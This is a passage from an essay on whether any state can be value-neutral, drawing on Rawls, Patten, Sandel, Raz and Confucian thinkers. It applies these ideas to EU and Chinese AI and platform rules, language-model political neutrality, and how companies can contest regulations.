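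Neither paper recommends a neutral law. Mei and Sag want each country to regulate according to its own history and values, and Ericson and colleagues want to replace market values with solidarity and redistribution.

### Who calls Europe neutral?

European officials do claim that particular rules are neutral. Thierry Breton told American legislators that the Digital Services Act is neutral about content, and German courts require the state to be neutral about religion. Breton's letter to Elon Musk did not live up to his claim, and it is fair to criticize such failures. But these claims concern how a state treats certain kinds of speech or belief, not whether it has values.

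The broader claim that the EU is neutral comes mostly from other people. Commentators imply it when they say that China imposes values while Europe prevents harm, and critics imply it when they write as if finding values in European law exposes something hidden. Even Bradford, the EU's best-known admirer in this field, doesn't call it neutral. In a passage that Mei and Sag quote, she praises rules that steer the technology industry "toward European values around digital rights and fairness".

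The EU claims to be committed to certain values rather than neutral, but it also claims to leave people free to reject those values, with a few exceptions such as Holocaust denial. If a chatbot were no longer allowed to argue for an unpopular but lawful opinion, that would be evidence against the second claim.

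## Can any state be neutral among values?

Philosophers who defend state neutrality think a state can have values but should not take sides between "conceptions of the good", their term for people's views about what makes a life worth living. A nun and a professional surfer have different conceptions of the good, and a neutral state would not treat either as better. The EU's open commitment to dignity and equality might be compatible with this kind of neutrality. But critics argue that no state achieves even this, and some infer that states differ only in which values they impose.

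### One law, three tests

"Neutral" can mean at least three things. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), defines them roughly as follows:

- **Neutrality of effect:** the state does not make one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, or it makes up for this when it does.
- **Neutrality of aim:** the state does not adopt a policy in order to make one conception more or less successful.
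- **Neutrality of justification:** the state's fundamental reason for a policy does not involve a judgement about how valuable a particular conception is.

Suppose a country makes all shops close on Sundays. Whether this is neutral depends on the test and on why the legislators did it.

| The legislators' reason | Justification | Aim | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers should have the same day off as their families | Passes | Passes | Fails |
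| Churchgoers commit fewer crimes, so more people should go to church | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Christian worship is part of a good life | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The Sunday closing law fails the test of effect in every row because a Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays loses two days of trade a week, while a Christian competitor loses one. Orthodox Jewish shopkeepers made this complaint to the U.S. Supreme Court, but in 1961 the Court upheld Sunday closing laws, reasoning that they now provided a common day of rest.

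Almost no law would count as neutral if judged by its effects. Even freedom of religion makes life harder for a sect that can keep its members only by force. The American philosopher John Rawls gave up on neutrality of effect for this reason. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on responsible AI, reports that he thought it impossible to achieve and futile to pursue, since institutions such as schools inevitably influence which views flourish.

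The test of justification has the opposite fault, because it counts too many policies as neutral. Patten imagines legislators who establish an official church because they expect citizens to respect the state more if it is associated with the majority's religion. They have no opinion on whether the church's teachings are true. Their reason is neutral, so their policy passes the test, even though an established church is a very clear example of a non-neutral policy.

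Patten therefore proposes another test, neutrality of treatment, under which the state's policies must accommodate rival conceptions equally. In his example, a local authority opens a field to any team sport. Nearly everyone wants to play softball, so the few cricket fans never have enough players for a game. The effects are very unequal, but the authority has offered both groups the same thing. If the authority taxed the goods needed for one way of life at 25 percent and those needed for its rival at 15 percent, it would treat the two unequally, whatever its reason.

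The Sunday law fails this test even if legislators only wanted to give workers a rest, because the day they chose suits Christians. A law that let each shopkeeper choose which day to close would come much closer to passing the test.

### Why be neutral at all?

Ronald Dworkin (1978), in *Liberalism*, based neutrality on the idea that a government must treat its citizens as equals. Charles Taylor summarizes the argument in *The Politics of Recognition*, although he disagrees with it. In a diverse society, only some people will share any particular idea of virtue. If the state adopts that idea, it tells everyone else that their view is worth less than the majority's, and so fails to respect them equally.

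State neutrality can't mean ignoring morality, or the state would have to permit burglary. Dworkin later separated ethics, which concerns what makes a life good for the person living it, from morality, which concerns how people should treat each other. A review in The New York Review of Books applies this distinction to laws against gay sex. The conservatives who defend these laws think a gay life is a bad life. On this distinction, the government may forbid burglary because it wrongs someone else, but it shouldn't forbid gay sex on the basis of an ethical objection.

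Charles Larmore, another American philosopher, thought a state should justify its basic principles the way two people should argue when they have to solve a problem together. If they disagree about something relevant, they can set the disputed point aside and look for premises they share. If they respect each other, they will do this even when one of them is strong enough to win by force.

*State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains why Larmore was dissatisfied with John Stuart Mill's older defence of liberty. Mill's principles leave people free to live as they like, but he justified them by the value of individuality, which someone who has taken a vow of obedience may reasonably reject. Larmore acknowledged that his own theory also rests on a value, equal respect, but he thought that people with very different ideals could share it.

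Rawls added an argument about power in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). He points out that people are mostly born into a political society and cannot easily leave it, that its laws are backed by force, and that in a democracy this force belongs to all citizens equally. He argues that people who reason freely and in good faith will always disagree about religion and philosophy, so it is unreasonable for some of them to use everyone's power to enforce their own answer.

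Suppose a believer wants to base the constitution on the doctrine that nobody outside the Church can be saved. Rawls replies that enforcing this doctrine would be unreasonable, whether or not it is true. He applies the same rule to liberals. He argues that a state that tried to unite a free society around a complete liberal philosophy, even one developed from his own theory, would have to be as oppressive as one that tried to unite it around the Christianity of Aquinas or Luther.

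### Neutral about the good life but not about justice

Rawls's state is not neutral about justice. It guarantees equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring would be consistent with his neutrality, because it enforces a view about how people should treat each other.

A nun and a surfer can live in the same country without agreeing on what life is for, but the state must enforce some answer about whether both may vote and who owns the convent's land. Rawls therefore looks for principles that both of them could accept.

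John Rawls uses the term "overlapping consensus" for agreement in which people with conflicting religious and philosophical doctrines endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons found in their own doctrine. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she believes God does not want forced worship. A follower of Mill might support it because he believes people learn by trying different ways of life, and neither has to accept the other's reason.

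Rawls first works out principles for free and equal citizens, and then asks whether people with various reasonable doctrines could come to support them in an overlapping consensus. This differs from a truce, which either side would break once it was strong enough to win, and from a compromise between whatever doctrines happen to be popular, which Rawls calls political "in the wrong way". If most citizens were racists, he would not make the principles slightly racist to win them over.

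The state Rawls describes also promotes some virtues. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he praises tolerance, fairness and a willingness to meet others halfway, and he wants schools to teach children their constitutional rights. He admits that this may make some children more liberal than their parents would like, which he regrets but considers unavoidable. The state teaches these virtues because free institutions depend on them, without judging whether a tolerant person lives a better life overall.

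### Can justice be settled first?

Michael Sandel (1994), in a review of *Political Liberalism*, doubts that a state can decide what is just while setting aside the moral questions that divide its citizens. Some liberals say the state should leave abortion to each woman because people disagree about when human life begins. Sandel replies that if the Catholic Church is right that a fetus has the same moral status as a child, abortion is comparable to murder, and tolerance would be a poor reason to allow it. He thinks the case for abortion rights can succeed, but only by arguing that the Church is wrong.

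His other main example is slavery. In 1858 Senator Stephen Douglas argued that the American government should be neutral on whether slavery was wrong and let the people of each territory decide. Abraham Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery could consistently be neutral about it.

Rawls would oppose slavery because it denies that people are free and equal. But he draws that idea from the political culture of modern democracies, and Sandel points out that American political culture in 1858 arguably accepted slavery. Rawls could answer that human equality is a moral truth, whatever a culture believes, but he would then rely on the kind of controversial claim he hoped to avoid.

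Sandel also argues that people disagree about justice, including immigration, hate speech and taxation, as deeply as they do about the good life. If disagreement is a reason for the state to be neutral about religion, it seems to be a reason for neutrality about taxes too. And if good arguments entitle the state to tax libertarians against their will, they might also entitle it to affirm that gay relationships are as valuable as straight ones. *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* makes a similar criticism, that reasonable people agree on only a few, very abstract political questions.

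Jonathan Quong, who defends Rawls in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), replies by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In the first, people share some basic premises but weigh them differently. Two citizens may disagree about how many immigrants to admit, although both care about the newcomers' prospects and about local wages. The one who loses the vote can still recognise the winner's reason as a reason. In the second, people share no relevant premises. If the state taxes an atheist to build a cathedral for the glory of God, its reason has no weight for her. Quong argues that reasonable disagreements about justice are of the first kind, while those about the good life often are not.

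This helps with taxes and immigration, but less with abortion, where people disagree about who is entitled to justice. It also depends on Quong's definition of reasonable people as those who accept that citizens are free and equal and should cooperate on fair terms, so anyone who rejects this is excluded from the start.

### Whom does a liberal consensus exclude?

Taylor thinks liberals should admit that they exclude some views, and he calls liberalism "a fighting creed". He discusses *The Satanic Verses*, the novel for which Iran's supreme leader called for Salman Rushdie's death in 1989. He argues that the separation of religion from politics has roots in Christian history, and that mainstream Islam does not draw the line in the same place. So he doesn't think this separation can provide the neutral ground where some liberals had hoped people of all cultures could meet.

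Taylor makes this remark in defence of a kind of liberalism, though people sometimes quote it as if it discredited liberalism. He thinks a liberal state has to forbid incitement to assassination, regardless of anyone's culture, and can do so without pretending to be neutral.

Taylor's model is Quebec, whose governments want French culture to survive. They make French available to people who want it and also try to ensure that future generations will speak it. Such a society is not neutral about the good life. Taylor thinks it can still be liberal if it respects people who don't share its goal and protects their fundamental rights, such as free speech and due process. He does not count the right to put up a shop sign in the language of one's choice as fundamental.

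Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argues more radically that a fully inclusive rational consensus is impossible because conflict is a permanent part of politics. In a French article, Mouffe (1995) had already accused Larmore and Rawls of imagining a consensus that excludes nobody, when every social order depends on relations of power. In her view, calling opponents "unreasonable" makes a political decision to exclude them look like a requirement of reason.

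But Rawls was fairly open about the exclusion. In a footnote to *Political Liberalism*, he wrote that a society has the task of containing doctrines that reject democratic freedoms, as it does war and disease. Mouffe also excludes some people. She wants political opponents to treat each other as adversaries to defeat in argument and elections, rather than as enemies to destroy, but only if they share a basic commitment to liberty and equality. She therefore disagrees with Rawls mainly about whether to describe the boundary as a demand of reason or as a political choice that people may contest.

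Quong answers that people can fall outside the consensus without losing their rights. The state doesn't have to find principles that a committed racist would accept, but the racist can still vote, own property and get a fair trial. Quong does not think these rights extend to undermining other people's rights, a view close to the reasoning behind militant democracy.

### Should the state promote good lives?

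Perfectionists think a state may promote ways of life because they are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) counts Aristotle, Aquinas and Marx as perfectionists in the historical sense, because they based their ethics on the development of human nature.

Joseph Raz gave the best-known liberal version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Steven Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, says the book combines liberalism with perfectionism, two philosophies that had traditionally been opposed. Raz thought a good life in modern society has to be autonomous, meaning that people largely shape it through their own choices. But not every choice contributes to autonomy. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with just enough food, who has almost no autonomy because he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later and whether to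 scratch his ear.

According to Raz, people need a range of worthwhile options, and the state should help provide it, for example by subsidising a theatre that would otherwise close. He thinks the state should rarely use force for this purpose, since imprisoning someone for living badly but harmlessly takes away nearly all of their options, good and bad.

Patten objects that when the state promotes good lives, it is unfair to people whose preferences don't change. Suppose the state subsidises opera to draw people away from musicals. Some people come to love opera and benefit, but those who still prefer musicals have paid for the subsidy through their taxes, and may also pay more for tickets as the audience for musicals shrinks. Patten also doubts that a modern society needs much help to offer enough options. He thinks the more common problem is that poor people and minorities can't access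 the existing options, and that fixing this is a matter of fairness.

Quong objects that perfectionist policies are condescending. An official who subsidises opera because people would otherwise spend their evenings badly treats adults as if they couldn't run their own lives. This seems right about some policies but too harsh about others, since a person may vote for an opera subsidy knowing that she'd be too lazy to go if tickets weren't cheap.

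The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Patten regards neutrality as an important consideration that others can outweigh, and he would accept a small subsidy if it saved opera from disappearing. Raz wants a perfectionist state to rely mostly on incentives. Lovett and Whitfield sort the principles by strength and argue that weak forms of both neutrality and perfectionism are compatible with a state that does not dominate its citizens.

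### From "no rule is neutral" to "all rules impose equally"

These objections show that a state can't be neutral about everything. A sceptic may draw a further conclusion:

1. A neutral rule would favour no values.
2. Every rule favours some values, at least in its effects or in the reasons behind it.
3. So no rule is neutral.
4. So every rule imposes values, and all of them do so equally.

The first three steps are plausible if "neutral" has this very demanding meaning. The fourth doesn't follow, because things that all fall short of a standard can fall short by very different amounts. No judge is completely free of bias, but it would be odd to conclude that a judge who takes bribes is no worse than the others.

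England and Pakistan both give one religion an official position, so neither state is neutral. In England, bishops of the established church sit in Parliament, but an atheist can publish a book arguing that God does not exist and that the bishops should leave Parliament. In Pakistan, insulting the Prophet Muhammad carries the death penalty. Asking only whether each state is neutral misses this difference, which is what matters most to the atheist.

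The inference is also mistaken because a rule can be neutral in what it does even if the values behind it are not. Patten gives the example of the United States staying out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with neutral Sweden. Its reason has nothing to do with impartiality, but the United States is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Similarly, a state might protect all political opinions because it believes, with Mill, that open debate reveals the truth. That belief is controversial, but the protection also covers people who reject it.

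Patten calls neutrality of this kind a "downstream" value, one that follows from other, non-neutral values. His own basic value is that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own conception of the good. This is also why he doesn't extend neutrality to people who want to deny that opportunity to others. They would be demanding from the state something they want it to refuse to everyone else.

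The sceptic is still right that, if every state relies on values, a liberal can't defeat a rival just by saying "you impose values and we don't". She has to say which values her state relies on, defend them, and explain what people who reject them can still do. Anyone who defends a rule as merely "accurate", as the FTC did with its proposed standard for AI, has to do the same.

### Neutrality by degrees in language models

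Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no language model can be completely neutral about politics either. A moderate answer is also a political position, and silence can favour whichever side is already stronger. But they borrow from Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it.

Four of these approaches to neutrality concern single answers. A model can refuse, give related facts without answering, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and disclose its bias. Others concern how a model behaves overall, such as whether it answers people with different politics in the same way. The last relies on people being able to choose among models with different slants. A law that gave every model the same slant would remove that choice.

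Each method has a drawback. For example, a model that refuses to answer is safe but not very useful, and if it refuses only one side's questions, it becomes biased overall. *Embracing Contradiction* treats such conflicts between versions of neutrality as normal, and cites these methods as evidence that developers can still put neutrality into practice.

Fisher and colleagues also tested how models answered political questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several reasonable views in 99 percent of its answers to questions of political opinion. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in about 21 percent of its answers. Both models are now old, and the measurements are rough because GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with the labels only 75 percent of the time.

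The researchers included 48 opinion questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in the test and decided that a model should answer them directly, without balancing different views. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69 percent of the time, which they counted as too cautious. Their standard of neutrality is therefore not neutral about human rights. Like Rawls, they exempt some principles from the rule that all reasonable views deserve equal treatment, and they describe their choice of desired answers as subjective.

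### A state that promotes its values openly

The objections to neutrality considered so far mostly come from people who accept liberal rights. Confucian philosophers offer a more basic alternative, in which one of government's main purposes is to make people better.

Huang Yong, in *自由主义的中立性、国家完善论和儒家思想* ("Liberal Neutrality, State Perfectionism and Confucianism"), argues that Western philosophers have overlooked part of the problem. Liberals and perfectionists disagree about whether the state should be neutral about conduct that affects only the person concerned, but they largely agree about what it should do when conduct affects others. Huang thinks the liberal view of such conduct is mistaken, and that Confucianism has the most to contribute here.

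In the *Analects*, his collected sayings, Confucius says that people governed by laws and punishments will stay out of trouble but have no sense of shame, while people governed by virtue and ritual will have a sense of shame and correct themselves. A liberal state may teach children to respect each other's rights, but it leaves most of their character to their families and relies on the police if this fails. A Confucian would ask why the state doesn't do more to shape people's character before they commit crimes.

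Three more points can strengthen the Confucian case. First, people learn honesty and care for their parents from others, and advertisers and entertainment companies will shape people's values even if the state does not. Second, liberal states also teach values, as the schools Rawls describes do, so a state that announces and explains its values is at least being candid. Third, a public standard of virtue also applies to rulers. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, held that a tyrant who abuses his people is no longer truly a king, and that killing him is not regicide.

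A defender could go further and say that a shared morality is like clean air. Everyone depends on it, nobody can maintain it alone, and people who publicly attack it harm everyone else. On this view, the state may restrict such attacks for the same reason it restricts pollution.

Liberals can accept much of this. Few object to schools that teach honesty, and Taylor and Raz would let the state do considerably more. But liberals would object to the comparison with clean air. Scientists can measure pollution independently of the factory, but people often disagree about whether a criticism damages public morality or improves it. If officials decide this, they have an obvious motive to classify criticism of themselves as harmful, and they lose a way of finding out when they are wrong. And since free people don't converge on a single doctrine, keeping one in place requires the permanent use of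 force that Rawls warned about.

Many Confucians would share the liberal's worry. The *Classic of Filial Piety*, an ancient text that Chinese schoolchildren once memorised, tells ministers to object when their ruler does wrong, and sons to object when their fathers do. In *Confucian Perfectionism* (2014), the political theorist Joseph Chan wants the state to promote particular goods such as family life and the virtues, mostly without coercion, and he keeps civil liberties as a safeguard for when virtue fails. His argument would support public money for teaching the Confucian classics, but not prison for an essayist who calls for a second political party.

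## Do European and Chinese rules differ in kind when compared one by one?

Every state favours some values, but states can still treat people who reject those values very differently. To see whether European and Chinese AI law differ in kind, it helps to compare particular rules instead of whole countries. Five features might mark the dividing line:

- whether the rule protects people or the state's standing;
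- whether it singles out a viewpoint;
- whether it requires a model to affirm something or only forbids content;
- whether free expression counts as a reason against it;
- whether the people and companies it binds can contest it.

### Does the rule protect people or the state?

The EU's nudification ban protects the person in the picture, while China's ban on inciting subversion protects the Communist Party's rule. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, treats this as the basic difference between the two sets of rules. It says Chinese risk classes depend mainly on a system's power to shape political discourse, and European ones on its potential to harm individual rights.

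China's filing rules fit this description because they single out services that can influence opinion, such as forums and blogs, or help people organise collective action (*AI Governance in Higher Education*, 2025).

Mei and Sag would dispute the European half of the contrast, because they think EU law uses rights as a means of keeping institutions stable. The Digital Services Act gives them some support. It places its heaviest duties on the services with the largest audiences and requires them to assess risks that include threats to public security.

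National laws sometimes go further. *The Regulation of Disinformation Under the Digital Services Act* (Ó Fathaigh, Buijs and van Hoboken, 2025) quotes the criminal code of Cyprus, which punishes spreading news that could harm "the public's trust towards the State or its authorities". This is close to China's ban on harming the nation's image. The Digital Services Act treats content as illegal if it breaks any member state's law, so its rules on illegal content also help to enforce this Cypriot law.

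The account of the Chinese rules is incomplete too, because the Interim Measures also protect privacy, reputation and health. Chinese courts take such interests seriously. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered two companies to compensate a voice actor after an AI product imitated her voice without her permission.

So this feature separates rules better than it separates countries. It also needs a test, since any government can claim to protect its people by protecting itself. One test is whether the rule also benefits the government's opponents. A ban on fake polling dates does, because it protects an election they could win. China's ban on inciting subversion applies to opponents even when they peacefully call for such an election. A Chinese official could answer that everybody suffers when a state collapses. That would justify a ban on inciting civil war, but not imprisoning Liu Xiaobo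 for his essays.

### Does it single out a viewpoint?

One simple test is to reverse the opinion in an answer and check whether the rule treats the new answer the same way. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models discuss Taiwan, notes that Chinese bans on inciting subversion and endangering national security extend to discussions of the island's sovereignty. A Chinese chatbot may argue that Taiwan belongs to China, but not that it is an independent country. Reversing a European chatbot's opinion on immigration does not change its provider's duties.

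A sceptic can object that nearly every rule about content burdens some opinions more than others. A ban on demeaning ethnic groups restricts racists more than anyone else, and a filter for election lies will remove more posts from whichever party posts more of them.

But a rule that burdens one opinion more than others may still allow it to be expressed. Under the ban on demeaning outputs, a chatbot can argue for fewer immigrants in civil terms, whereas a Chinese regulator would reject the case for an independent Taiwan however civilly it was put. It therefore helps to ask whether a rule leaves a model at least one way to express the opinion.

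This reply creates a problem for defenders of European law, because a strict hate speech law may also leave no lawful way to express the opinion that an ethnic group is inferior. Such a law is a viewpoint rule for that opinion, and its defenders have to argue that the law may exclude it. How many opinions a rule excludes, and how important they are, then matters as much as whether it excludes any.

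### Does it require affirmation?

Perhaps Europe mostly tells companies what to avoid, while China tells them what to promote. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, found roughly this when they compared the AI ethics principles of a Chinese government committee with those of an EU expert group. The European principles are mainly limits and strict requirements, while the Chinese ones describe ideals to work towards and use the word "promote" throughout.

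European and Chinese rules mostly do not differ in kind when compared one by one. Nearly all the Chinese rules that regulators can test are bans, while Europe requires companies to label AI-generated content. Labeling is a much smaller demand than endorsing a doctrine, however.

A more serious objection to relying on this feature is that a ban can have much the same effect as a command. The Chinese rules forbid dissent and discourage refusals, so a user who asks a hundred questions about one-party rule will get description and praise but never criticism, even though nobody has ordered the chatbot to praise anything.

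Requiring affirmation still makes a rule worse, because it removes the option of staying silent. A requirement to affirm a doctrine is strong evidence of a value mandate in the strong sense, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against such a mandate.

### Does free expression count against it?

In Europe, free expression is a legal reason to narrow a rule. The Digital Services Act requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they reduce risks, and its Article 14 requires "due regard" to those rights when they enforce their own terms and conditions. The risk reports that large platforms publish each year cover free expression alongside illegal content and child safety, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

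The Interim Measures commit regulators to weighing security against development, so a company can argue that a requirement is too expensive or would slow innovation. The company has no comparable basis in the text for arguing that a requirement would silence people, and the constitution's guarantee of free speech is subordinate to the interests of the state.

Critics of the EU can reply that it is easy to consider free expression and then restrict it anyway. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues collected figures from the reports companies file under the EU's disinformation code. TikTok reported removing more than 250,000 videos in the EU before the 2024 European Parliament elections. YouTube reported almost 19,000 removals under its disinformation policy, and LinkedIn over 20,000 in a separate report.

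A better test is whether free expression ever prevails over a restriction. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whom Ukraine had convicted for handing out, just before an election, a forged newspaper report that the president had died. The court held that the right to free expression covers discussing information even if people strongly suspect it is false. The case very closely resembles election disinformation, and the ruling applies in every EU country.

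Even a popular law can also be struck down for restricting free expression. On 14 August 2026 the French Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for children under 15, partly because it restricted free expression disproportionately, as A&O Shearman's *Minors’ Access To Social Media* (2026) reports. The French government had to stop, even though its aim was to protect children. The ruling's effect may not last, since a month later the European Commission proposed a regulation with the same minimum age for opening an account without a parent.

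### Contesting a rule in the EU

A company that receives a decision under the Digital Services Act can ask the EU's General Court to annul it, then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Several companies have sought annulment, and Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the retailers Zalando and Amazon lost challenges to their designation as very large platforms and have appealed.

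The pornography site Stripchat lost its case in the EU's General Court in October 2026. Its owner had reported about 31 million monthly users, but the Commission calculated about 62 million, above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that the court let the Commission reject the company's figure as long as it gave sufficient reasons.

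The Commission also loses court cases. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the fees it had charged Meta and TikTok for supervising them, because it had set the calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026) covers a partial win for Meta under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms.

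X is challenging its €120 million fine, which was partly over its blue checkmarks. According to Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*, X says the investigation was insufficient and the prosecution biased.

X and related parties have brought separate actions. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists the eight arguments X.AI Holdings makes in one of them. The company says the Commission relied on undisclosed evidence, refused full access to its file, and imposed a fine for a period before the company existed. It also says the Commission's reading of the rule against deceptive design conflicts with the Act's aim of promoting free speech. MLex's *Details of X's Digital Services Act appeal published in EU Official Journal* (2026) adds that the actions include a plea of illegality, an argument that the legislation behind a decision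 is itself unlawful.

In September 2026 the U.S. Justice Department applied to support X in court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson replied that the Commission was ready to defend its position there. A foreign government can thus help a hostile company challenge the Commission in the EU's own courts.

None of these cases directly tests whether the Commission may press a company to suppress a lawful opinion, so Husovec's red line is still a scholar's argument, however convincing. The €200 million fine that Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, received in May 2026 doesn't directly test this either. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the fine concerned the platform's assessment of risks from illegal products.

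Users have weaker ways to challenge decisions than companies do. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues cite early research that found that platforms' reasons for removing posts were short and automated. The independent dispute bodies can't bind a platform. Peers adds that the courts haven't settled whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the Act.

People can also try to change the law. The European Parliament and national governments amended the AI Act in July 2026, two years after adopting it, and a party may campaign to repeal it. The EU's founding values are harder to change because a treaty amendment needs the consent of all 27 member states. A country that rejects those values can still leave the EU, and its citizens can argue for leaving, as British campaigners did.

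### Contesting a rule in China

China's legislature added the core socialist values to the constitution in 2018, in a package of amendments that passed by 2,958 votes to 2. The same package added a sentence on the Party's leadership to Article 1, which also forbids disrupting the socialist system. Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating the constitution, because the power to interpret it belongs to the legislature's standing committee. Since 2016 the Supreme People's Court has told judges not to cite the constitution as the basis for a civil judgment, but in 2021 it told them to use the core socialist values when explaining their judgments.

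Companies and citizens can still sue if they think an administrative act has infringed their lawful rights, according to LexisNexis' text of the *Administrative Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2014)*. They can first ask the agency system to reconsider, or go directly to court, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*. The agency then has to prove that it acted lawfully, and the losing side can appeal once.

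So if regulators suspended a chatbot for inciting subversion, its provider could, at least on paper, argue that the answers did not incite subversion. Arguing that the rule was wrong would be much harder, because the courts review "the legality of administrative acts" and the law bars lawsuits against general rules, according to the translation on ChinaFile. The Interim Measures are a general rule. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes them as a binding measure that seven national authorities issued jointly.

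The Cyberspace Administration is also hard to challenge in court because it doubles as an office of the Communist Party, and administrative lawsuits don't cover Party decisions. A company that sued it would still need its cooperation to file the next model. No AI company seems to have publicly challenged the political content rules in court.

There is another route for challenging the rules themselves. Under the chapter on recording and review in the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023), ministries file their rules with the State Council, China's cabinet, which can change or annul them. Citizens can write to suggest a review, but the government makes the decision, and the person who complains has no right to a hearing before an independent judge.

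Lobbying has been more effective at changing Chinese AI rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes these rules as the product of repeated discussion among officials, academics, companies and think tanks. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reports that the government substantially revised the draft Interim Measures after public comments. The draft had required a security assessment for every public generative AI service. The final text kept the political bans but requires the assessment only for services that can influence opinion or mobilise people, as Library of Congress (2023) explains.

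Public objections sometimes get speech restrictions dropped too. In 2023 a draft public-order law would have punished clothing or speech that hurt "the feelings of the Chinese nation". Tens of thousands of people commented, many fearing that the police could use the phrase against almost anything, and the legislature dropped it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that under the Chinese rules "the individual's recourse is thin". That is too harsh for someone like the voice actor, who had a company to sue, but fair for political content. The Interim Measures let users report a service that breaks the rules, so a user can report an answer as subversive but has no grounds to report a chatbot for refusing to criticise the Party, because the refusal breaks no political rule.

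The ban on inciting subversion also restricts arguments against the ban itself. A Chinese chatbot can't help a user argue that the Party should give up power and that the ban should be repealed too, because the ban forbids that argument. European rules, by contrast, allow a chatbot to help a user write a speech for repealing the AI Act or a legal complaint against the Commission.

### May the Commission write the codes and enforce them?

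ADF International, a legal advocacy group that supports X, objects in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) that the Commission acts as regulator, prosecutor and judge. "Judge" is an exaggeration, since the EU courts can cancel a fine or change its amount. The Commission has also investigated and fined companies under competition law for decades, subject to the same courts.

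The objection is much stronger for the disinformation code and election guidelines, which are formally voluntary, because the Commission helped write them and also judges whether a company that departs from them complies with the Act.

In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel, the Commission also wrote to X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube about illegal content and disinformation, asked for answers within 24 hours, and mentioned penalties. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues report that 28 civil society organisations objected, accusing the Commission of treating disinformation as if it were illegal content and warning that pressure for fast removal leads platforms to block lawful posts.

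A company that gives in to such pressure may never receive a decision it could challenge. The EU courts generally don't allow direct actions against non-binding texts. In 2018 they ruled that even Belgium could not challenge a Commission recommendation on online gambling. A national court can ask the Court of Justice about the validity of some non-binding texts, but this requires a suitable case and a willing judge.

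In a 2020 case against Russia, the European Court of Human Rights held that an official warning can interfere with free expression if ignoring it could lead to liability. It also required the law behind such a warning to protect people from arbitrary decisions. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues think these principles raise doubts about whether the Digital Services Act limits the European Commission tightly enough.

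The combined powers therefore weaken the contrast with China but don't remove it. A company that refuses to follow a European code can force the Commission to issue a formal decision, which the company can then challenge in court. Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023 without having to leave Europe. Peers also points out that the Act sets a very high threshold for banning a platform, essentially requiring that the platform refuse to remove illegal content and that a court be involved. The Chinese authorities had Toutiao removed from app stores in 2018 without meeting any similar requirements. In Europe, users have the most reason to complain, since a company may accept a hint that does it little harm but deprives them of an argument.

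### Seven rules

The table compares seven rules on the five features. The first five rules apply in the EU or in some member states. Several answers are matters of degree.

| Rule | Mainly protects | Singles out a viewpoint? | Requires affirmation? | Free expression counts against it? | Open to contest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing help with biological weapons | People | No | No | Yes, but it weighs little | Yes |
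| Nudification ban | People | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bias duties in hiring | People | No, though they rest on a contested idea of equality | No | Yes, but it is rarely at stake | Yes |
| Bans on Holocaust denial | People and the democratic order | Yes, a narrow one | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reducing lawful election falsehoods | Voters and elections | Not on paper, perhaps in practice | No | Yes | By companies more than by users |
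| China's ban on inciting subversion | The state | Yes, a broad one | No | Hardly | Hardly |
| China's duty to uphold socialist values | The state and its doctrine | Yes | On paper, but rarely in tests | Hardly | Hardly |

Refusing to help with biological weapons is the easiest case. A model that won't explain how to make a virus more contagious treats a communist and a libertarian the same, and both can still argue that the rule is too strict. A biologist with a harmless question may also be refused an answer, but not because of her opinions.

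The bias duties look almost as easy to judge, but American critics would say that they do depend on viewpoint. The critics have a point about the reasons behind the duties, but a hiring tool's output usually contains no opinion to reverse. A recruiter may publish an article calling bias checks nonsense, as long as her company's tool doesn't discriminate.

Bans on Holocaust denial are a harder case because they openly fail the viewpoint test, and courts sometimes refuse to weigh a denier's free expression at all. But people have contested these laws, and in 2007 Spain's Constitutional Court struck down the ban on merely denying genocide, while letting the state punish justifying it. In 2005 nineteen French historians publicly called for the repeal of France's laws about history, including the one on Holocaust denial, and nobody prosecuted them for it. A chatbot may also argue for repeal, even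 in a country where it may not deny the Holocaust.

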